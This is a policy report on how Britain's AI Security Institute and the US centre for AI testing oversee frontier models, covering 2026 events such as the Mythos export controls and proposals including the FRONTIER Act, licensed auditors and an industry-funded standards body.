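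A workable compromise would give the regulator the legal right to demand a model and have the institute test it once, on the regulator's behalf. The law would state which findings the institute must hand over, such as that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, and let other exchanges stay confidential. The regulator would still need a few technical experts of its own to judge the quality of the tests. Otherwise, the institute would in effect be making the regulator's decisions.

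### The government's case for waiting

Burnham's government has not ruled out a law. On 23 September 2026 the AI minister wrote to Byrne that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). But it wants international agreement first (Business Quarter, 2026) and hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to get it.

Burnham set out four principles on 30 November: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the exchange with MPs, the prime minister suggests that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. The principles largely correspond to the gaps the committee identified, but they are not yet binding. According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham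 "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

Narayan had earlier given the human rights committee a more general reason for caution. According to UK Parliament's record of the session, the government wanted first to build expertise inside the state, above all through the institute, and the minister doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit a technology that changes so quickly. The latest Budget supported this approach with an additional £500 million for frontier testing and cyber defence together. Expertise does have to come before competent regulation, but three years after the institute's launch, Britain has more of it than almost any other country, so the argument for waiting is weaker.

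Narayan also argued, less convincingly, that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. The minister told the Labour conference in the autumn that there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the copyright claim to lawyers. John Buyers of the firm CMS thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material generally risks a civil lawsuit, not a criminal conviction. The rule also concerns training in Britain, and Getty Images had to drop the training claim from its British case against the developer Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place there. Copyright law therefore does little to stop a company from training a dangerous model abroad and offering it to British users.

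The government's best argument is that most frontier models come from abroad. If a British testing law led a developer to withhold its models from Britain, British businesses would lose the use of them and the institute might lose its early access. Britain is a smaller market than the European Union, which already applies its rules to models built elsewhere. But the argument has limits, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have staff and customers in Britain.

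The record of voluntary access only partly supports the government's position. In 2024 the Commons science committee was already worried by reports that the institute could not get some developers' models before release. By May 2026 access had improved enough for a minister to tell the Commons that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with" all the frontier companies before deployment, according to Westminster Brief. This is a weaker claim than saying it had tested all their models. Four months later Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), and the 17-day loss of access followed. On 3 December the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written answer, published as *USA: Anthropic* (UK Parliament, 2026), that the institute "continues to test the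 world's most capable models prior to their deployment".

So voluntary access works most of the time, but Britain has little control over when it fails. The Commons science committee had already warned in July, after American restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Britain had no testing law, and this restraint did not protect it. A law might still have made matters worse by giving companies a second reason to stay away.

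The danger of losing access is a reason for care over compulsory testing and the power to halt a release, because both could delay a product. It is a much weaker objection to mandatory incident reports or to a regulator's right to read safety evidence in confidence, which need not delay a launch and would give companies less reason to leave the British market. Parliament could legislate for these two measures while the G20 talks continue. The Commons committee recommends pursuing domestic law and an international convention together.

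## The United States centre for AI testing

Most frontier models come from American companies, so the testing office in the US Commerce Department is the most obvious body to examine them. The office has had three names since 2023, and Congress has never established it in law. An administration can therefore change its work, leadership and publications without congressional approval, and the Trump administration changed all three in 2026.

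### Three names

President Joe Biden directed the Commerce Department to create the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, most of which companies adopt voluntarily. NIST was used to working with industry and was not known for punishing it, which probably made developers more willing to hand over their models.

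In August 2024 the institute signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. NIST specialises in measurement, but much of the government's knowledge of weapons is held by other agencies. The institute therefore set up a taskforce called TRAINS, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It brought in experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking.

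The institute survived Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025, but it had no part in the AI summit in Paris soon afterwards. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft announcement that kept most of the institute's duties and the word "safety" in its name, but on 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that a week earlier he had told an audience that people wanted somewhere to find out whether a model was safe, but that "we're not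 going to regulate it".

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the same core mission under a new name. That was largely true of the testing. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate their models and help write guidance. But under the new mandate it was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and give much more weight to foreign competition. It was to compare American systems with those of adversaries and check the adversaries' systems for back doors. It was also to become industry's "primary point of contact" in government and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. That last task is hard to reconcile with testing, since the centre now has to defend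 American companies' products to other governments while checking the same products for danger.

The centre got its third name in autumn 2026. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and by 30 September NIST's general web page on AI was titled *Super intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This time the centre's tasks did not change. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 text nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", though it no longer mentions NIST's Information Technology Laboratory by name.

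### Money and staff

Congress provides the centre with $10 million a year. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. It is spreading the loan over two years, which adds $5 million a year for now. Transformer's budget figure of about $15 million a year, published in July 2026, includes the loan. The Associated Press figure of $10 million, published on 8 November 2026 in a story that ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), counts only the money from Congress.

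The loan also explains why the Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the centre's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. The centre's regular funding is $10 million, the same as its first budget, although the number of powerful models and the cost of testing them have risen a great deal.

The centre has less than a third as many staff as the British institute, probably a few dozen people. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists six technical teams in April 2026, including teams for hacking, chemistry and biology, and the security of AI agents, and 17 tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan had given the centre. In July the head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, and Transformer reported that the centre was widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in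 Washington. The Associated Press has since reported departures.

### From April to November 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. He began on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post story summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department gave Mitchell a milder account, saying Burns was still going through the hiring process when it decided "to move in a different direction". The department appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's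 Office of Science in Trump's first term.

On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the centre evaluate their models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the details had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by the following Monday. The link produced an error message and later led to the centre's home page. The department gave no reason. The deletion did not cancel the agreements, and the centre kept testing models, but outsiders lost an official account of what the companies had promised.

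Trump then put other agencies in charge of part of the centre's field. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, created a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the three agencies in charge are the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lost a third of its staff under Trump. The order asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before anyone else outside the company gets them. The NSA's director helps set the threshold for these models and has the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch the agency's errors.

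A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The administration was increasingly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That may justify some secrecy, but the centre's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, and it could have published summaries without the dangerous details.

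Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers improve their tests. He also said the centre's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid insecure models.

The centre continued to publish about Chinese models. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese open-weight model that had come out a month before. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an OpenAI model from the previous December, and in hacking it matched an Anthropic model from February. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. The public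 might want this kind of information about American models too, but in practice the halt seems to have mainly affected reviews of those models, which are the ones most Americans use.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent director.

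In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped. Lawmakers were also criticising the administration's broader AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). The administration finished its voluntary testing framework that month but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The NSA took a key role in the programme, and its deputy director would not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

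The centre still publishes guidance on how to test AI models, but it has largely stopped publishing what its own tests of American models found. On 24 November it released for comment a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It has also published advice on handling incidents during training and evaluation. The Associated Press therefore slightly overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

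### The decision on Mythos and Fable

In June the administration also made its most forceful intervention against an AI developer, and the centre had only a small part in it. Anthropic had at first limited access to its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking ability. In the second week of June the company released a public version with more safeguards. Within days Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) reports that the official concern was the models' offensive cyber capabilities.

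Export controls require a company to get a government licence before supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. American law can also treat supplying a foreign national inside the United States as an export. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the new controls restricted Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to US citizens, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. An online service can't easily check every user's citizenship, so a restriction on foreigners can also cut off Americans.

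The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, according to Transformer, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. Politico named seven officials who gave their views when the White House first responded to Mythos: Lutnick, Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, three White House aides and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls. Nobody from the centre was on the list. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

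Officials also listened to business leaders. Amazon took its concerns about safety at Anthropic to Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for testing AI. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The department lifted the controls by the end of June, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans, according to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site.

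Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which is probably right, though the evidence is not conclusive. Much of it comes from unnamed officials, and a technical briefing can change a minister's or secretary's mind without reporters hearing about it. The centre also measures hacking ability, the stated reason for the controls. But if its tests had decided the matter, Lutnick would have had good reason to cite them, to justify the controls or to show that lifting them was safe. The reported reason for lifting them was the company's plans.

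The Commerce Department had both the testers and the legal power to act, while the British government does not have both. But no rule required the department to impose export controls after a bad test result, or to have a test result before imposing them. Anthropic could not look up what level of hacking ability was too high, and nobody outside government could judge whether the decision fitted the evidence. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, call the export power an opaque "kill switch". They warn that an administration could use it to ignore any future AI law unless Congress ties the power to that law's standards.

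The centre had an equally marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer also notes that the developers' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The centre may have found some and reported them only within government, but the public has no way of knowing whether it did.

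### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns lost the job. An Associated Press story of 8 November may describe the same change, though the arrangement in it is looser. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

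Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official gave The Information a practical reason: coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly, and the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to the people making decisions on AI.

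The Mythos decision partly supports the hopeful reading. The people with influence in June had access to Trump and Wiles, and the centre's staff did not. An expert who works near Cairncross is more likely to be heard before a decision than one at NIST, whose main campus is in Maryland. The British institute benefited in a similar way when its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister.

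But more of the record supports the critics. The White House has already removed a director because of a former employer, and Cairncross helped to stop the centre's reports. Staff would now answer to Cairncross, whose office is also withholding the testing framework. No evidence has appeared that anyone altered a finding, but it would be hard to tell while the reports are unpublished. The extra money has not appeared. The arrangement's informality makes matters worse, because Congress has no written terms to examine. The centre could easily gain influence over the government's decisions while telling the public less about the models.

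### How independent the centre is

The centre has even less protection than the British institute, and the White House has tested that protection more often. The six questions about independence have these answers:

| Question | Formal position | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who can abolish it? | The administration, without a vote in Congress | Lutnick changed its name and mission in 2025 by announcement |
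| Who appoints and removes its head? | The Commerce Department, with no fixed term | The White House forced out one director after four days, and the post has been vacant since July |
| Who pays? | Congress, through NIST's yearly budget | Regular funding has stayed at $10 million, with a temporary loan on top |
| Who decides what to publish? | The administration, since no law gives the centre a right to publish | Administration officials told it in June to stop publishing its reviews of models, though it kept testing them |
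| Who controls access to models? | Developers, through voluntary agreements | Companies cooperate, but the NSA now has a key role in pre-release testing |
| What follows from a bad finding? | Nothing automatic | The administration took Mythos and Fable offline with little apparent regard to the centre's tests |

Several bills in Congress would write the centre into law, which would change the first answer and could change some of the others. The third answer is the most favourable on independence from industry, because taxpayers, rather than the companies it tests, fund the centre.

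Companies can still influence the centre in other ways. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that the centre's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry, since it relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's contact point. A developer that dislikes a test can decline the next one. However, OpenAI has publicly asked for more money and support for the centre, so at least one company it tests does not seem to want it weak. A company that has just seen the government take a rival's models off the market has good reason to prefer predictable technical testing to decisions by a handful of officials.

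## Proposals for a stronger American oversight body

Anthropic and OpenAI both called the American government's handling of new models in June 2026 excessive, according to a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal carried in July, and Silicon Valley leaders complained that officials were deciding each case as it came. Several proposals would replace this approach with a more predictable one. Some would strengthen the Commerce Department's testing centre, while others would create a separate agency, license private auditors or have the industry pay for its own watchdog. Congress has enacted none of them, so at the federal level outside checks on developers still depend largely on the developers' consent.

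### Writing the existing centre into law

The most modest plan is the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill from Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind much of the AI legislation in the House. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the centre a basis in law, so an administration could no longer abolish it by announcement. It authorises $20 million a year in public funding from 2027 to 2032, double the 2026 figure, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

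Obernolte called the funding in his own bill "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money and promised to settle the amount later.

Legal status would do little to solve the centre's other problems. Obernolte's larger draft law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), contains a similar provision. In that version the commerce secretary appoints the director, and the appointment clause mentions no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The centre would draw on public information, information that companies volunteered and private auditors' reports. A law like this would not have kept Collin Burns in the job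 beyond four days, and it might not have stopped officials from halting the centre's reports. It would at least give Congress a list of duties to hold the centre to, and the unanimous vote suggests that it could pass.

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, proposed a much larger version of CAISI in 2025. Its *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The British institute's budget falls within that range of running costs.

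CAISI+ would need its own computers, with between 128 and 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. The main difficulty would be protecting them, because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The federation therefore wants a facility with no connection to outside networks that could withstand an attack by a foreign state, which would take a long time to build.

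By law, the director of CAISI+ would be the president's principal adviser on AI risk, with the right to put warnings in the daily intelligence briefing and to call emergency meetings of senior security officials. That would address the centre's problem in June, when it had little say in the decision on Mythos. It would do less for the public, because the director could advise the president without publishing anything. To address this, the federation proposes annual reports to Congress, a review by the Government Accountability Office after three years and a study of the centre's science by the National Academies. The federation would not immediately give CAISI+ the power to demand models or documents, but it asks the White House to study whether the centre needs that power.

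### An independent agency with licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes moving the government's AI testers out of the Commerce Department and making them a regulator. The agency would have several commissioners with staggered terms, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, works in much the same way. The new agency could be funded by fees from the companies it regulates, as drug companies' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration.

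The agency's main power would be to refuse a licence, of which there would be three kinds:

- a training licence for any developer that wants to train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which would have to explain how it would manage the risks and shut the system down;
- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would have to track their hardware and know their customers;
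- an application licence for anyone building a product on a licensed model.

The first two thresholds are consistent with each other. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ operations a second would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Finishing in a few months would require a far bigger facility, and so a licence. But about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard product in 2023, can reach 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the agency would have to license many data centres whose owners have no plans to train a frontier model.

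ControlAI would also ban some systems outright, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI, and a board of experts could order a dangerous model shut down. The second ban would now affect the leading laboratories' daily work, since METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. ControlAI would presumably regard that as the reason for a ban, but the agency would begin by ordering the country's most valuable AI companies to stop something they already do.

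The agency's independence is also less secure than it looks. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that two Supreme Court decisions will seriously erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. In *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. *Slaughter* arose from President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Staggered terms do little to protect commissioners whom the president can dismiss early.

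The plan is no easier politically, since in spring 2026 the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. ControlAI concedes that moving the testers has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that Congress might prefer to leave them in the Commerce Department or put them in another department. Either choice would make the bill easier to pass but would give up most of the independence that sets this plan apart.

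### Licensed private auditors

One section of the Great American AI Act would instead create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the government licenses to check AI developers against set standards. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft is 269 pages long, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

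The audits would apply to companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The model would have to do so by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The system would work like this:

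1. A would-be auditor sends the centre's director a plan that sets out its tests, its methods and how it would get problems fixed. The director grants a licence only after finding that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
2. Within a year of the law's enactment, each covered developer hires a licensed auditor, which then reports every six months. The developer must open its unredacted records, staff and systems to the auditor. It can set reasonable security rules, but the auditor has to report any important limit on what it saw.
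3. The auditor tells the centre whether the developer is following its own published safety framework, and whether that framework and the developer's safeguards hold catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It also recommends corrections.
4. The developer has 30 days to tell the centre what it is doing in response, and must attach the auditor's signed opinion on whether that is enough. If the auditor later learns something that overturns an earlier finding, it must report this within seven days.
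5. The auditor can refer violations to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who have joined the scheme. It must do so within seven days if a violation poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The attorneys general can seek up to $1 million per violation per day and a court order to comply.

The director would have to withdraw the licence of an auditor that lost its independence, used obsolete methods or verified models that turned out not to be safe enough.

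The draft does not require anyone's approval before a release. Zweifel-Keegan points out that it relies on audits after training and gives no federal agency a veto, so a company could release a new model between audits. The audit section lets the government fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor, withholding access, failing to report or misleading the centre, but does not mention ignoring the auditor's advice. A developer that broke its own framework would face fines under a different section, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, but one that followed a framework its auditor thought too weak apparently would not.

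It is also unclear what the auditors would measure. The draft counts risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is, so it allows more danger from more useful models. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is ten deaths, and a model that speeds up medical research might well save more lives than that. If the chance is one in fifty, the expected toll is 200. No existing test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so two competent auditors could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

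Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped to develop the idea of IVOs, sees the lack of good tests as the best reason to have IVOs. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Hadfield says Congress should not simply fund the centre to do the testing because the tests don't exist yet. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Hadfield argues that compulsory audits would turn this work into an industry and attract money and talent to the science of measurement. That is plausible, but a developer obliged to buy an audit wants a clean report at a reasonable price, and may have little interest in paying for a harder test.

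### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the audit provisions as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they described it as part of the same larger framework. The bill fixes several of the draft's faults.

The proposal would require a yearly audit to check whether a developer follows its own framework, if the developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Any competent outside auditor could do this, as long as neither side had a financial stake in the other and the fee did not depend on the result. Only the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need a licensed IVO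 to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

The IVO would report at least every six months and would also examine models that the developer used only internally. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The developer would then have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials could challenge the redactions. The draft's audit section had shielded the reports from freedom of information requests and did not require anyone to publish them. The new bill would also let an IVO keep its licence after certifying an unsafe model if it had found the fault and recommended an adequate fix. Under the draft, it could have lost its licence even if it had warned the developer.

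The bill's largest addition is a power to stop a model. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to Hadfield, Anthropic complained in June that the government had shown the company almost none of its evidence. Under the bill, the secretary would have to set out the facts and reasons in writing before issuing a final order, and any order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. But the secretary would need a technical assessment only if the department had already published methods for making one. The secretary would also have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, who would license the auditors, but could overrule that official.

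Some companies and models would still not be covered. A laboratory that spent billions on research before it had much to sell would fall below the revenue thresholds, and the government could raise those thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government licensed the first one able to do the work, so it would never begin if none qualified.

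### Who should choose the auditor

In both versions the developer chooses its auditor and presumably pays the bill, so it could choose the most lenient licensed firm. To prevent this, the sponsors propose making auditors disclose their funding and revoking the licence of any that lose their independence. The FRONTIER Act also requires a yearly government report on whether the auditors are independent in practice.

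Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the changes but asked for more in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). ARI's rival proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have government staff do all the examining at first, with a permanent team assigned to each developer, as the Federal Reserve does when it supervises the largest banks. Private auditors would join later, and only for risks where the government had certified that enough good auditors existed. The developer would initially choose one auditor to work alongside the government. In the last phase, the developer would choose one auditor and the government would assign another, so that a lenient report would be easier to spot by comparison.

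Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator controlled, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its income from one company. ARI also rejects the legal immunity that the draft and the FRONTIER Act both offer. Under both, nobody could sue a licensed auditor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the auditor's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. The argument for some protection is that a small firm could not survive a claim for billions of dollars and might never enter the market. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners also checked the same models, and would withdraw it once the public relied on the private auditors.

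The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would address the same conflict of interest with fewer government examiners. A new federal body would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each. Auditors would have less reason to please a developer that hadn't chosen them. But because participation would be voluntary, the company that most needed a strict auditor could stay out.

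ARI's plan has the strongest safeguards against industry influence, but it requires the most from government. ARI argues that the government can maintain the expertise and would lack only capacity as the number of models grows. The centre's record in 2026 suggests that political pressure is another risk, because the centre had good testers but the administration stopped it from publishing their findings. Examiners inside the government would face the same pressure, whereas a private auditor with a legal duty to report would be harder to silence.

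### Where the bills stand

The AI Security and Innovation Act has got furthest, with a committee vote in June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Great American AI Act was only a discussion draft, and CAISI+, ControlAI's agency, ARI's blueprint and the clearinghouse are proposals from outside Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

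The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper reports. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour then opposed it too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that many observers thought the draft unlikely even to leave committee.

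One likely reason is that it would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. California and New York already had such laws, and Illinois was about to add one requiring outside audits. The federal audit requirement would also have lapsed after three years, and developers would have had a year to hire their first auditor, so the states would have given up their own rules for about two years of federal audits.

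### An industry-funded watchdog

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed another design on 14 July 2026. It borrows from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation, which is a private body that oversees its own industry under a government agency's supervision. The SEC supervises FINRA but leaves it much of the everyday oversight of American brokerage firms, which fund it.

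Hassabis proposes a Frontier AI Standards Body with a board of independent technical experts. AI companies would pay for its staff and computing power. They would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The body would develop these tests with government agencies and national laboratories. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Claims Journal reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all praised the plan.

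Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new body would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had the proposal, but Trump had not yet looked at it. Officials had not settled who would pay, what the body would test or exactly what the SEC would do. The SEC exists to protect investors, and at the time neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public. The administration would probably need a new law to make this kind of testing compulsory.

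An industry body could pay higher salaries than the centre can, and companies might accept it more readily than a new federal agency. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), three former officials and policy specialists, identify five problems with the idea in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, and offer a remedy for each.

On independence, Nguyen and colleagues argue that the closest parallel to companies paying their own evaluators is the credit-rating business. The firms that issued securities paid for the ratings, and the public lost trust in them in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA reserves a majority of its board for members from outside the industry, but those members' interests can change over time. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore keep industry money away from the standards that define "safe". Companies would pay for shared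 testing tools, and public-interest institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, would run the evaluations. This division is sensible, but companies would still make long-term financial commitments to the system and could threaten not to renew them.

An AI evaluator would face a national security problem that FINRA never has, because it will make discoveries that are themselves dangerous. It will also be an obvious target for spies, since it will have early access to every leading laboratory's models. Working too closely with the intelligence agencies could turn it into a branch of them, but keeping too much distance could leave it unaware of what they know. The proposed remedy is a small group with security clearance that passes on information about threats but does not write the tests. Rules made in advance would determine which results are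 public, which go only to the developer and which are secret.

The third problem is legitimacy. Governments in London, Brussels, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept the verdict of an American industry body, and the public may not trust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen and colleagues want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protected funding for tests of AI's effect on people's rights. The White House's decision in September to keep new models from the British institute is unlikely to have increased allies' trust.

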